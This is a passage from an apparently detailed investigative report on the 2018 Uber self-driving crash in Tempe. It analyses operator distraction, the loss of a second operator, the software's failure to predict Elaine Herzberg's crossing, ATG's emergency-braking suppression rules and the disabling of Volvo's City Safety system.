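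These figures may be too pessimistic. Vasquez steered before she braked, and a clear warning might have made her brake sooner. Slowing the car, even without stopping it, would have given Herzberg more time to get out of its path and made any impact less severe. Even so, the possibility of a last-second warning is the weaker of the two arguments for a second operator.

The stronger argument is that a second operator would probably have changed Vasquez's behaviour from the start of the trip. A television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the drive. It is hard to imagine her watching it beside a colleague, especially since ATG encouraged operators to report each other for breaking safety rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. ATG dismissed two other operators, Adam Caplinger in Pittsburgh and Flavio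 Beltran in Tempe, for taking photographs at work. Caplinger took his on his first day alone, and both told Wired that they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

Both men were explaining their own dismissals, so their accounts are weak evidence on their own. The 18 phone violations that ATG found between April 2017 and February 2018 could have provided a better test, because they came from months with two operators per car as well as months with one. But the NTSB published only the total, without dates, so nobody can tell whether violations became more common after the change.

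If a colleague's presence had kept Vasquez's eyes on the road, she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, by the NTSB's estimate, and would "likely" have been able to avoid her or hit her at a lower speed. Visual Expert, a website that published a long critique of the investigations, argues that people who supervise self-driving cars perform considerably worse than people who are driving. It accuses the police of ignoring this problem and the NTSB of reaching a conclusion that contradicted its own analysis of it. The problem is a fair reason to treat two to four seconds as generous, since an operator who was looking ahead might still have waited for the car to brake for Herzberg. A second operator would more likely than not have prevented the death, but mainly by keeping Vasquez off her phone.

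### Whether two people watch better than one

A second observer does not necessarily make a car safer, because each person may rely on the other. As an invented example, suppose a driver working alone misses one in 100 of the car's dangerous mistakes, and a colleague catches half of those. Together they miss one in 200. But if the driver relaxes because somebody else is watching, and misses two in 100, the pair misses one in 100, the same as the driver alone. If company instead keeps the driver alert, and the driver misses only one in 200, the pair misses one in 400. A colleague's effect on the driver can therefore matter as much as the mistakes the colleague catches.

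The former operators all said that having a second person in the car kept them alert. But Uber's San Francisco trial used two employees per car, and one of those cars still ran a red light.

How a company divides the work probably matters. Uber insisted that the driver alone was responsible for safety, which had one advantage, that drivers had less excuse to leave the watching to someone else. The spoken checks also helped, because it is easy to notice when a driver who is supposed to call out every pedestrian has gone quiet.

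Most other companies that discussed their practice in March 2018 used two people. Jalopnik wrote to all 52 companies with a permit to test in California. Its article *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* reported that, of those that replied, only Waymo used drivers on their own. Toyota said its two employees were "in constant verbal communication". Ford had one person watching the road and another watching the system on a laptop, which was the arrangement Uber had given up. Companies with two people in the car had more reason to reply that week than companies with one, so the survey may overstate how common pairs were. J. Christian Gerdes, an engineering professor at Stanford, told CityLab that he always had a second person in the car, even though he tested on closed tracks.

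Waymo's policy resembled Uber's on paper. It allowed solo drivers only with hardware and software that it had already validated, and used pairs for anything new, including new cities and types of road. Waymo switched to solo drivers in 2015, after a million miles of testing, and Uber reached a million miles in the same month that it began to merge the two operators' jobs. But Waymo had taken six years to drive that far, while Uber had taken less than three and did much of its driving with software that needed human intervention about once a mile. Mileage was a poor guide to whether the car was ready for a lone operator. In his email of 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller urged Uber to bring back the second operator.

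By 2025 some companies were removing the person from the driver's seat but keeping one in the passenger seat. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, that June, each car had a "safety monitor" in the passenger seat, according to The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans* (2025). The self-driving truck company Aurora put an observer in its trucks, but insisted that the observer would not drive and that the trucks did not need one to operate safely. The newspaper pointed out that driverless trucks are a less attractive investment if the company has to pay someone to sit in each of them.

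Other companies have moved the second operator out of the car. Baidu launched its robotaxis in China with remote operators who could take control if necessary. In February 2026 US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Aurora, how often their remote staff had to help the cars. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report on their answers. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how many cars one remote worker can safely look after.

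## Operators' phone use and the camera footage that was rarely checked

Before the crash, between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 operators using their phones at the wheel. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Its test cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings.

### The phone rule and the 18 violations

According to the NTSB, ATG barred operators from using a hand-held device while driving a test car, and from texting or dialling even when stopped in traffic. They could use a mounted, hands-free device for official purposes such as navigation. ATG's disciplinary policy put any physical use of a phone in the most serious of three categories, along with taking drugs at the wheel, and the penalty was dismissal. Uber told CityLab that it had a zero-tolerance policy.

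ATG retrained nine of the 18 operators instead of dismissing them, so it did not apply the penalty consistently. Those nine may have committed lesser breaches, but the NTSB published no details of individual cases.

The figure of eighteen is a minimum, because ATG told the NTSB that it checked footage infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. It therefore mostly caught people who had confessed or whom a colleague had seen. The two operators who described their dismissals to Wired fit this pattern. Adam Caplinger reported himself for taking a photograph at a red light. Flavio Beltran had designed the "It Can Wait" poster that reminded his colleagues in Tempe to leave their phones alone. An operator in a passing car saw him photographing a plane's contrail.

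Caplinger's case also shows that an operator who admits to using his phone may not know how much he used it. When managers played him the video, he saw himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember doing. "My eyes did go to my phone a lot more than I realized," he said.

The 18 make up 7% of the 254 operators in Tempe, or 4.5% of the roughly 400 in all of Uber's test cities. The second figure is probably closer, because the NTSB attributed the violations to ATG as a whole and Caplinger worked in Pittsburgh. But both headcounts date from around the time of the crash, after a year of rapid hiring, so the average workforce over those 11 months was smaller and the rate of violations higher. However, staff turnover meant that more people did the job than were employed at any one time, which lowers the share who broke the rule. If ATG had an average of 250 operators,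 a plausible figure, it caught about eight per 100 operators per year.

The number of operators Uber fired for using phones is uncertain. The NTSB reported nine between April 2017 and February 2018, but Uber's spokesperson told CityLab it was "roughly a dozen". The spokesperson gave no dates, so the higher figure may include dismissals outside that period.

These percentages don't measure how likely an operator was to be looking at a phone at any given moment. To estimate that, ATG needed to know how many checks it had made as well as how many violations it had found. Eighteen violations would have been alarming if ATG had made 50 checks, but in 5,000 random checks they would have suggested that most operators obeyed the rule. ATG kept a record only when a check found something wrong, and IEEE Spectrum reported that Uber could not give the NTSB logs showing whether or when it had checked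 for phones.

### How ATG used its cameras

The car that hit Herzberg had a fleet-monitoring device with three cameras, facing forward, backward and into the cabin. Managers could watch the recordings after a trip, but nobody watched live. One supervisor told Wired that the company did not want operators to feel spied on and mostly trusted them to police themselves.

That objection is reasonable for live surveillance but weak for reviewing recordings that ATG was already making. Supervisors were busy, and the programme was adding miles quickly. Barentine, the Tempe trainer, said that managers' regular checks, ride-alongs and improvement plans for weak performers seemed to drop off.

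Regular checks would not have taken long. With 16 supervisors for 254 operators, watching ten minutes of each operator's footage a week would have taken each supervisor about two hours and 40 minutes. The NTSB pointed out that regular reviews could also have shown whether operators kept their hands over the wheel, and helped supervisors coach operators who were losing concentration.

ATG relied instead on operators to report each other. Once most operators worked alone, the nearest colleague was usually in another car and could probably see very little at night. ATG therefore lost much of its best source of reports, and it did not check more often to make up for the loss.

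ATG was also lax about drug testing. Its policy called for tests before employment, at random and after accidents, but Vasquez never took one. She wasn't tested even after the crash, though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no evidence that she was impaired, but it cited the missing tests as a sign that ATG enforced its safety rules poorly.

### Vasquez's record

Nothing in Vasquez's file would have prompted a check of her footage. No colleague had reported her, ATG had never disciplined her, and she had earned a bonus for her work in the last quarter of 2017. Barentine remembered her taking the training so seriously that she seemed stressed, and a supervisor said she would go to her manager with suggestions about the cars.

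The operators' bonus depended on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, all of which a manager could judge without knowing where an operator looked while the car was driving. The Tempe operator had spent 152 hours in automated mode, but her supervisor told investigators that he had never reviewed a video of her at work, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone else at ATG had. Her clean record is therefore very weak evidence that she had been watching the road.

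The NTSB's published analysis of the operator's gaze covers only the trip that ended in the crash, so it doesn't show whether she had looked away on earlier shifts. If she had behaved similarly on those shifts, a supervisor who watched a few minutes of the footage would very likely have noticed. If that night was unusual, a weekly check would probably have missed it, and only an alert inside the car could have helped.

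### Where she was looking

The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on her first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue as the crash. A car travelling at the speed limit there covers a third of a mile in that time.

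In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one began six seconds before impact, just before the car's sensors first detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

The Tempe police also counted how often the operator glanced away from the road, but reports of their count differ. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) gives more than 200 glances in 22 minutes, while a detective later told a grand jury that he had counted at least 166. According to Courthouse News, the police found that her eyes were off the road for almost seven of the nearly 22 minutes that the car was moving. Wired gives an average glance of 2.56 seconds. At that length, 166 glances come to 7.1 minutes, close to the police total, and 200 would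 take at least 8.5, so the lower count is probably more accurate. Seven minutes out of 22 is 32%, very close to the NTSB's share for the longer period.

Police said the operator looked up half a second before impact, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu Before Fatal Self-Driving* (Sperling, 2018), while the NTSB put it at about a second. In either case, she had no time to stop.

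### Watching or listening

Hulu's records show that Vasquez's account was streaming the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the whole trip. They cannot show whether she was watching it. Cabin video showed her smirking and laughing at times, but she could have been reacting to the audio alone.

Her account changed over time. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use until she called 911. She also told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's records contradict her claim that she was monitoring the interface, and the Hulu records contradict her claim about phone use, at least for her personal phone. The cabin video also shows her taking a phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of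 the console.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), later gave a different explanation in *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the county prosecutors. They said that she was only listening to the show over the car's Bluetooth, and that the phone near her knee was her work phone, on which Uber required operators to follow a constant stream of messages in Slack, a workplace chat app.

| Account | Personal phone | Work phone | What she was looking at |
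|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez to the NTSB, 2018 | In her purse | On the passenger seat | The tablet |
| Prosecution's evidence to the grand jury, 2020 | Near her right knee, playing the show | Location not specified | The show |
| Kratter and Morrison, 2022 | On the passenger seat, playing sound | Near her right knee | Work messages |

The lawyers' best evidence is the colour of the phone cases. The work phone had a black case, and the personal phone, the only one with the Hulu app, had a gold one. The lawyers said the cabin video clearly showed the difference. If so, the video would establish which phone the operator put in the console, but not whether she could see the other one. The bottom of the console was out of the camera's view, so the video cannot show what was on that phone's screen.

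Other evidence makes part of their story plausible. They said Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to stay alert. Ryan Kelley, a former operator with no stake in her case, told CityLab that "you could listen to music or sit in silence".

The lawyers' version conflicts with what Vasquez first told investigators. She said that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that neither phone was in use, whereas the lawyers placed the personal phone on that seat. The lawyers were also trying to get the charge dropped. In the earlier *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Kratter and Morrison went further and argued that she was doing exactly what Uber had told her to do. A judge denied that motion, according to ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash*. The ruling did not settle what she was looking at, because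 the motion concerned what the grand jury should have heard. Prosecutors had argued that they did not have to present every alternative theory at that stage and that she could raise hers at trial.

Vasquez was more likely watching the show, given her changing account, but the public evidence does not rule out that she was looking at the work phone. If her lawyers were right, ATG would look worse, because it would have banned phones at the wheel while requiring operators to read messages on one. In both versions, she looked away from the road for about a third of the time the car was moving, in front of a camera ATG had installed.

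### Long shifts and repeated loops

The two former operators who spoke to CityLab said their eight- to ten-hour shifts on repeated loops caused fatigue and made it tempting to look away, though Uber said they could rest whenever they needed to. Kelley also said that sitting in one position while the car kept braking hard had affected his health.

Vasquez's official schedule was similar. She worked from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m., Friday to Monday, a shift she had asked for. She got one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. ATG also recommended a break of up to 20 minutes after every two and a half hours of driving, but it had no fatigue policy beyond its February 2018 memo to supervisors.

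Unless the records are incomplete, she spent far less time at the wheel than her shifts or the former operators' description would suggest. The NTSB gives a total of 234 hours, including manual driving. Even if she drove all of them after 25 October 2017, when she began training to work alone, she averaged only 11 or 12 hours a week. The loop where the crash happened accounted for 18% of her driving time.

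A long shift does not explain the crash either. Vasquez started work at 7:30 that evening, after a day trip to see her family in Tucson, and had been driving for about 45 minutes. She had the chance to sleep for seven hours the night before, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The former operators' complaints are better evidence of risks across the fleet than of what went wrong that night.

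### Automation complacency

People who supervise an automated system tend to monitor it less well when it seldom fails, which researchers call automation complacency. The NTSB based its account of complacency partly on work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), and cited evidence from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is lower when the task is simple. Davies and Parasuraman (1982) found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

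Those settings are quite different from a test car, but there is also evidence from cars. Wired describes a trial that Google began in 2013, in which employees commuted in its self-driving cars. Google told them to watch the road and be ready to take over. Instead they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept on the highway, and Google ended the trial within weeks. The NTSB blamed driver inattention and overreliance on automation, among other causes, for crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. Both involved cars that could steer and adjust their speed but needed constant supervision.

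In 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention and alert those who are not. The problem and one possible remedy were therefore public before Herzberg died, but ATG installed such a system only afterwards.

ATG's operators noticed the effect themselves. They told Wired that it was easier to stay focused in the early days, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes. The former Tempe operator whom Uber had dismissed for using his phone told CityLab that after an hour or two without a takeover, an operator might be tempted to look away, because "if anything happens, the car is going to react". He also recalled cars braking for steam rising from a pothole, and an operator who had seen that could easily assume that the car would stop for a person.

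J. Christian Gerdes, the Stanford engineer, described the opposite experience with an early form of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. It could detect only moving objects, so drivers knew they had to watch for stopped vehicles. He thought such limits made these systems safer in some ways than more capable ones.

Better software can therefore make testing more dangerous. In an invented example, the software makes a dangerous mistake every 200 miles and the operator misses one in 100, so there is a crash every 20,000 miles. If the software improves to one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, but the operator, who is needed less often, starts to miss one in ten, there is a crash every 10,000 miles. The crash rate doubles even though the software is five times better. To make testing safer than before, the company has to keep the operator's misses below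 one in 20.

Nobody knows the real numbers for ATG. Its cars still needed frequent help on many roads, which reminded operators there that the software could fail. The danger was greatest on familiar routes that the cars usually handled well, such as the Mill Avenue loop. Takeovers would also have been least frequent on those routes, so a manager watching only the takeover rate would have had no reason to worry.

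Complacency may not fully explain what Vasquez did. The show started playing about three minutes before her car reached public roads, so she did not simply drift into distraction during the trip. The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both can be true, because after 152 hours in automated mode she may have expected the car to cope and decided that looking away was safe. Beltran saw a large difference between his photograph and looking at a phone for seconds at a time.

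Whether an operator's attention drifted or the operator deliberately broke the rules matters more for judging Vasquez than for judging ATG, which needed to guard against both. ATG told operators to keep their hands and feet over the controls, partly to keep them vigilant. It also put up posters and punished the people it caught breaking the rules. The NTSB concluded that ATG had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or developed effective measures against it. Operators who replaced those dismissed for looking at a phone faced the same long stretches with nothing to do. Eighteen violations in 11 months could have come from a careless minority or from a problem with the job itself, and ATG could have found out which by checking a random sample of the footage it already had.

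## Known limits in pedestrian prediction and emergency braking

ATG relied on its operators to catch the software's mistakes. On Mill Avenue, the software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without predicting that she would walk into the car's path. It did so only 1.2 seconds before impact, and rules that ATG had written then kept it from braking hard.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs those seconds from data that ATG supplied. Investigators checked the speeds against Volvo's own recorders, and the two agreed. Only ATG's system recorded how the software had labelled Herzberg, so nobody outside the company can check that part, but ATG is unlikely to have invented a record that reflects badly on it.

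### How the software predicted movement

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). Most labels came with a "goal", an assumption about where such objects usually go. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along the lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history (the places where it had already been) to predict several possible paths for it. If one of them crossed the car's path, the car changed course or speed.

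When the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions. If it relabelled a vehicle as a bicycle, for example, it started tracking again as though the bicycle had just appeared. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

The NTSB table of the last 5.6 seconds, slightly condensed, runs as follows.

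| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
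| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected Herzberg first because she was about 350 feet away, near the limit of the lidar's range, and it also estimated her speed. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new, unknown object and had no speed estimate for her.

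Over the next four seconds she walked steadily from the left-turn lanes, across the left through lane and into the path of the car. The software registered her as a series of different objects. It predicted that each would either stay still or travel along the left lane, and so would not enter the car's path.

At 1.5 seconds the software labelled her "other" again, but by then she was partly in the car's lane, so it planned to steer around her on the right. That would have worked if she had been stationary, but she was walking from left to right, into the planned path. Within 0.3 seconds there was no longer room to pass, and the software registered an emergency.

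### Why it never predicted that she would cross

According to the NTSB's investigation, ATG's software could label people as pedestrians anywhere, but it did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If it kept the pedestrian label on someone, it could still predict a mid-block crossing from the person's observed speed. The missing goal made the label less useful than it should have been, but it doesn't explain why the software classified Herzberg as "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". The NTSB mixes up these two failures when it gives the missing goal as the reason the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

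The NTSB did not establish why the labels were wrong. One plausible reason is that a person pushing a bicycle looks, from the side, partly like a cyclist and partly like a pedestrian, and the software may have had few such examples to learn from.

Losing the tracking history made the wrong labels much more harmful, because the software could not build up a record of movement across the road when the label changed every few tenths of a second. But keeping the history might not have been enough. The table shows no change between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds, so the software apparently kept the label "bicycle" for a full second, during which Herzberg walked about five feet sideways. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the assumption that bicycles follow lanes than to the evidence that this one was crossing them.

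A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have avoided the emergency. The car was then roughly 48 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop under ATG's own braking limits. It could therefore still have stopped for Herzberg after the software had been wrong about her for three seconds, provided the software had identified her as crossing by about 2.2 seconds before impact.

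### The rules for emergencies

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by exceeding a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). A deceleration of 7 m/s² is hard braking, a little over three-quarters of the maximum that police found the car could reach on that road. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so limiting it makes the brakes come on gradually.

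In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which ATG called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alarm sounded when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

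Herzberg's case easily met the definition of an emergency. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres from the point of collision. To stop in that distance, it would have had to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s², which was above ATG's limit but within the car's ability.

The following illustrative calculations assume that the car kept going straight and that braking began 1.2 seconds before the actual impact, with no suppression.

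| Braking | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|
| What happened: gentle slowing for a planned turn | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | About 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the most the car could manage | Stops about five feet short |

The estimates in the last two rows are optimistic because brakes don't reach full force instantly. With a 0.2-second delay, full braking would have ended in an impact at about 14 mph instead of a stop. The estimate in the second row is slightly pessimistic because the car was already slowing for its turn. If braking had added to that slowing, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph.

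The jerk limit mattered more than the limit on deceleration. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s², but it had only 1.2 seconds before hitting her, so it could not have reached that maximum even without action suppression. ATG raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ after the crash.

Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would also have delayed the car by about 0.4 seconds, long enough for Herzberg to walk another two feet. She might then have got clear, because the damage to the car was slightly towards the passenger side, which means she was already more than halfway across its front.

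By the time the one-second suppression ended, the car was less than four metres away. Stopping then would have taken about five times the braking force the tyres could provide. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for Vasquez or the car to do anything useful.

### Whether the rules made sense

A car that brakes hard for things that are not there may be hit from behind. ATG told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression to avoid such false alarms, which could have caused needless extreme manoeuvres. That risk is a serious reason to wait a moment before braking, and the NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable in a system still under development.

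Concern about false alarms is a much weaker argument for what happened after the delay. The one-second check was meant to weed out false alarms, and Herzberg was still in the car's path when it ended. By then the car had better evidence that the hazard was real, yet it was programmed to slow gently because a collision had become unavoidable. This rule had the perverse effect that the car would brake as hard as it needed to stop for a person who came into its path 60 metres ahead, but would barely brake for someone at 20 metres.

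The delay also gave the operator little help. ATG had set aside one second for a takeover, but the operator got no alert that one was needed. Vasquez took about 1.7 seconds to brake after she looked up, so the delay could help only an operator who had already seen the danger.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018) that testing a car without usable emergency braking could be reasonable if the safety drivers were good, since developers expect prototypes to have gaps. But he saw no good reason for the car not to sound an alert when it detected a probable obstacle. False alerts might annoy operators, and too many would teach them to ignore the sound, but an alert, unlike sudden braking, does not cause rear-end collisions.

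An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have sounded only about 0.2 seconds before Vasquez looked up. To help her, it would have had to sound while the software was still switching between labels, for example 3.8 seconds before impact, when an unidentified object was moving in the next lane. That would have required ATG to treat the software's uncertainty as a reason to warn the operator.

Templeton also suggested a less risky way to brake for doubtful obstacles. A car could brake readily when nobody was close behind, but only with more certainty when someone was. ATG's cars had rear-facing radars and cameras, so they had at least the basic equipment to try this.

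Early accounts of the rules were less precise. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published in May 2018, said that the software recognised the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, and gave the threshold for such braking as 6.5 m/s². Uber said at the time that it did not enable emergency braking under computer control, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Fortune (2018) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that attributed the failure to tuning that led the system to determine that the car "didn't need to react right away".

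The later record supports the broad point about tuning but shows two different constraints on the software. For most of the approach, it predicted no collision, so it had nothing to react to. It predicted one only in the last 1.2 seconds, and then held back from braking. The car could still brake at up to 7 m/s² when that was enough to prevent a collision, so some reports were wrong to say that ATG had removed hard braking completely.

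### Volvo's automatic emergency braking

Volvo's City Safety system could detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and it warned the driver before braking. Volvo had given ATG the access it needed to disable City Safety during automated driving.

ATG and Volvo told the NTSB that their systems could not safely run together because their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. They also said the car's brake controller had no way to prioritise one command over the other if both systems tried to brake at once.

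These were real engineering problems, but ATG had solved them by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018. It had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. That took nine months at most, while ATG was also making many other changes. It could presumably have done the same work before the crash if it had considered Volvo's system important enough.

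ATG switched off City Safety, the factory system that would brake to soften an impact it could not prevent, without giving its own system that ability. The NTSB concluded that ATG's system was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the factory system.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the car's video. The simulated system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

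In the 17 successes, braking delayed the car enough for Herzberg to walk out of its way. This result depends on Volvo's assumption that she kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The video shows her looking over her shoulder at the car about a second before impact. If she had stopped when she saw it, she would not have got out of its way, even with the extra time.

Volvo's simulation also assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which is generous for a dark road. In the simulation, the system recognised the danger as soon as Herzberg was fully within range of both radar and camera, at 50 metres. The car was doing nearly 44 mph when the simulated braking began, slightly above the 43 mph that the NTSB gives as City Safety's top speed for pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety could take up to 28 mph off the car's speed for a pedestrian, or 30 for a cyclist, but slowing from nearly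 44 mph to under 10 is a reduction of more than 33. The slowing already under way for the turn accounts for only a few mph of that.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, but two outside tests support its finding. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, found that a 2017 Volvo saloon with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. Thatcham Research, a British motor-safety centre, came closer to the conditions of the crash by driving the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

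City Safety would very probably have prevented the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed at impact. Its success in 17 of the 20 variations does not mean it had a 17 in 20 chance of saving Herzberg, because the variations were not a random sample of what might have happened. Its warning alone might have been enough. Vasquez began to steer about a second after she looked up, so an alarm 2.5 seconds before impact could have had her steering with more than a second to spare.

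### What ATG knew before the crash

ATG had chosen its emergency rules and arranged for City Safety to switch off, so it knew about both before the crash. It also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them. In one part of its final report the NTSB says that operators met jaywalkers "routinely" during automated driving, and in another that they met them "occasionally", but either way nobody at ATG should have been surprised by one.

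There was good reason to expect pedestrians at the crash site. The median on Mill Avenue had a pattern of red bricks that looked like a footpath, and four signs telling people not to cross there. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on about 500 feet of the road in 24 hours, although a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. No pedestrian had been hurt on that stretch in the ten years before the crash.

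ATG's cars had recorded their surroundings on each of their roughly 50,000 trips along the route. Some of those recordings probably showed people crossing, and ATG's staff regularly reviewed parts of its video to improve the software. They could have searched for objects whose labels kept changing as they moved across the road. Nothing published shows whether anyone did, or whether ATG understood before the crash how badly the loss of tracking history could distort a prediction. The NTSB says ATG had already planned some technical changes, but not which ones.

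In November 2018 Business Insider's *Uber insiders describe infighting and questionable decisions* drew on interviews with seven current and former employees, as well as internal emails and documents. All seven said that engineers knew before the crash that the software had trouble recognising various objects, including pedestrians, or predicting where they would go. According to an email the reporters saw, the software could not always determine how to respond when something partly blocked the car's lane, as happened 1.5 seconds before impact.

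The employees spoke anonymously and after a death, when people can easily remember earlier doubts as clear warnings. One of their more specific complaints was that the car was bad at detecting things within a couple of metres, and one developer worried about a toddler in a car park. This complaint has no bearing on the crash, but the NTSB independently supported it by recording that the car's short-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors were not in use at the time.

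The sensors detected Herzberg without difficulty at 350 feet. ATG could have tested a case like hers safely by simulating a person pushing a bicycle across an empty road. But according to the employees, ATG had hardly invested in simulation, and one called what it had "utter garbage". ATG hired a respected simulation engineer only in February 2018.

Poor communication may explain why ATG trained its operators to expect jaywalkers but did not account for jaywalkers in its software. An engineer who had worked closely with Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, told Business Insider that one team would not know when another had disabled a feature. If that is right, the engineers who limited the brakes may not have known how often the software lost track of people, and the managers who removed the second operator may not have known how little the car would do in an emergency.

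### "Bad experiences" and the chief executive's ride

Some employees suspected that ATG had limited the car's braking partly to make its rides more comfortable. In November 2017, according to Business Insider, Eric Hanson, a member of the product team, sent out a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics". It set a target of no more than one "bad experience", such as sudden hard braking, per ride.

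Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They said sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so it was "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its ability to brake hard.

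ATG's leaders wanted a smooth ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, on his planned visit in April 2018. Staff called it "Dara's ride". Employees told Business Insider that Meyhofer and his senior colleagues feared Khosrowshahi would close the programme. Fortune (2018) reported in the week after the crash that Khosrowshahi had cancelled the visit.

The link between that ride and the braking decision is less certain. The target of one bad experience was set for a big demonstration at the end of the year, not for Khosrowshahi's visit. Business Insider's main article said the decision "may have been" partly an attempt to please him. A shorter article by Matousek and Bort, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, made the same claim without the "may". Neither article quotes a document that gives comfort as the reason. The closest evidence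 is one employee's remark that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride.

The two-day gap suggests a link, but engineers seldom redesign a car's emergency behaviour in two days, so they may have started before Hanson's document arrived. The measure was not new either, since ATG was already counting bad experiences months before Khosrowshahi joined Uber. At the rates Anand reported for March 2017, an 11-mile ride would have included one or two bad experiences on a route like the Arizona State University loop and five or six on one like Scottsdale Road. ATG was therefore close to the new target on an easy route but far from it on a difficult one.

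ATG stopped carrying passengers in the same month, which supports the employees' suspicion. With no passengers for the time being, a comfort target mainly served future demonstrations.

There is also good evidence that false alarms were a problem. Employees said the car's reactions to tree branches kept coming up at weekly meetings. They said it mistook the branches' shadows for obstacles, while Uber said it stopped only for actual branches. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* reports that in December 2017 the former operator Ryan Kelley spent three hours in Pittsburgh in a car that braked hard for anyone walking on the pavement. The ride gave him a pounding headache and blurred vision. Other drivers complained too. Rob Shoup, the manager responsible for safety, tried the car, then suspended testing on that route and referred the problem to the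 engineers.

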